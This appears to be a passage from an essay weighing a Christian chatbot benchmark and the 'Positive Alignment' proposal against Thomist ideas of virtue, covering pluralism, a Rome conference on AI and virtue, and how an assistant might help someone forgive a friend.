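More than a billion people use AI systems each month, and most of them are not Christians. If developers trained general-purpose models to do well on the Christian benchmark, a Hindu who asked about forgiving a friend might get a lesson on Ephesians. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, warns more broadly that a system designed to promote flourishing can contain hidden values, push users toward them and present this as kindness. Christians have reason to worry too, because other authorities could use the same methods. China, for example, already requires generative AI to follow "core socialist values".

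Skytland and colleagues reply that they do not present the Christian account as a standard for everyone. Their scores measure how well a chatbot's answers fit one tradition, and they invite others to build their own tests. This is a good defense of the benchmark as a measuring tool, but it would not justify training everyone's chatbot to score well on it.

They also argue that supposedly neutral replies reflect a worldview. A chatbot's advice to forgive for the sake of healing, for example, implies a view of what forgiveness is for. In *Educating in the Age of AI*, Vera (2026) makes a similar point about technology in general. Vera's example is cars, which can encourage an individualistic outlook, although people with good habits can resist it. Laukkonen and colleagues agree that nobody can design an AI system from "a view from nowhere".

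This seems right, but some defaults assume more than others. A doctor who treats a stranger's knee without mentioning God does not teach the patient atheism. Likewise, a chatbot that offered several kinds of reasons to forgive, or asked what the user believes, would assume less than either reply in the example.

Christians do not entirely agree on a standard either. Skytland and colleagues left sacramental theology out of their questions because churches differ about it, yet they fault models for avoiding "sacramental or covenantal language" when discussing relationships. A Catholic might also ask why the better-scoring reply about forgiveness never mentions confession.

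Laukkonen and colleagues would let users and communities choose which standard a model follows. They want developers to build models that many communities can adapt, with many centers of oversight instead of one. A Catholic school could then use a chatbot that follows Catholic teaching and tell people that it does. This is the best answer to the pluralist objection because people would know which standard they were getting, although children, who rarely choose their own school, would have little say in it.

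Laukkonen and colleagues admit that the proposal is not neutral. It depends on valuing liberty, which some cultures rank below stability or authority. Aquinas would also disagree with their description of flourishing as "user-authored", because he thought people choose how to live but not what would fulfill them. He could still accept much of the proposal, since charity has to be voluntary.

### Can AI be a tool for virtue?

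Laukkonen and colleagues compare most research on AI safety to a psychology that studies only mental illness. They propose "positive alignment", or building systems that remain safe and also actively support flourishing. At the University of Notre Dame's *2025 Summit on AI, Faith, and Human Flourishing*, the philosopher Meghan Sullivan similarly called safety, transparency and privacy an "ethical floor" and recommended virtue ethics as well.

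Laukkonen and colleagues want researchers to follow users over time to see whether an assistant helps them grow or makes them dependent. One measure is whether people can later do alone what the assistant first helped them do. This suits Aquinas's account better than scoring the assistant's replies does, because he thought people acquire virtues by practice. But someone who had learned to write more convincing lies would also pass this test, so researchers would still need some view of which abilities are worth having.

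In March 2026, Thomists discussed these questions at a conference called "Artificial Intelligence: A Tool for Virtue?" at the Angelicum, the Dominican university in Rome. Mares reports in *Can AI be a tool for virtue?* that most speakers gave a cautious no. Alejandro Crosthwaite, a Dominican professor, said that virtue is "right reason embodied in a self-determining agent", so a language model can only imitate it. A model might still help people become virtuous, as the life of Antony helped to change Augustine even though a book has no virtues. Crosthwaite thought it was more pressing to ask what kind of people AI helps to form, and he warned that people who let it replace their own judgment will become less prudent.

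Father Jean Gové, who coordinates a Vatican research group on AI, read aloud from Anthropic's document guiding its model Claude. The company hopes Claude will be "good, wise, and virtuous" but does not define these words, and the audience laughed. Gové said Anthropic was doing more about ethics than its competitors, but that its document gives Claude no hierarchy of goods and no final end. He hoped it would at least make Claude a safer tool. A Thomist could hope for slightly more, because Aquinas held that unbelievers can have real virtues, so an assistant could encourage honesty without telling people what their final end is.

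The philosopher Angela Knobel compared AI to an opiate, which people should use only with extreme caution. She said students learn to write when a teacher shows them where a draft falls short and makes them try again, and that computers are not very good at this. Chatbots can now criticize a draft in detail, so her stronger point is that growth is uncomfortable and few people seek it on their own. A student tired of revising can ask the chatbot to write the essay, which a good teacher would refuse to do.

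Other Catholics are more hopeful. Shiner (2026), in *Catholic AI leader likes new tech's chances to serve evangelization*, quotes the head of a Catholic AI company, who thinks AI could be "one of the greatest vehicles for evangelization in history". A chatbot can explain the Creed to someone at any hour, but explaining a belief is only part of spreading it, and Aquinas thought that faith itself was a gift from God.

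### What an assistant could offer

Suppose the user struggling to forgive her friend consults an assistant that follows Augustine and Aquinas as far as it can without assuming she shares their faith. The assistant could ask what happened and whether she is safe. It could explain that she can forgive her friend without trusting her again, and tell her if her story leaves out the friend's side. If she wanted a religious answer, it could explain what her own church teaches and where other Christians disagree. It could help her think through a letter and leave the writing to her.

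The assistant could also leave her some questions to think about. A Vatican address published by the Holy See Press Office (2025) raised concerns about AI's effect on people's "capacity for wonder and contemplation". Skytland and colleagues ask whether people understand less deeply when a machine immediately answers questions that their communities expect them to struggle with. Nobody has measured this for religious questions, but an assistant would be nearly as useful if it sometimes suggested a walk or a talk with an old friend.

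The assistant should not claim to be her friend in Aquinas's sense, which requires mutual goodwill and a shared life. It cannot give her grace, absolve her sins or know where she stands with God. It also should not speak as though it had her church's authority. Skytland and colleagues point out that users may trust a model too much when it echoes their theology, although it is only reproducing patterns from its training data.

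Skytland and colleagues say that nobody should use their benchmark to certify a model's theology or to replace a pastor's judgment. Neither benchmark tested whether an assistant makes people flourish, so a company should not advertise a high score as proof that its assistant does.
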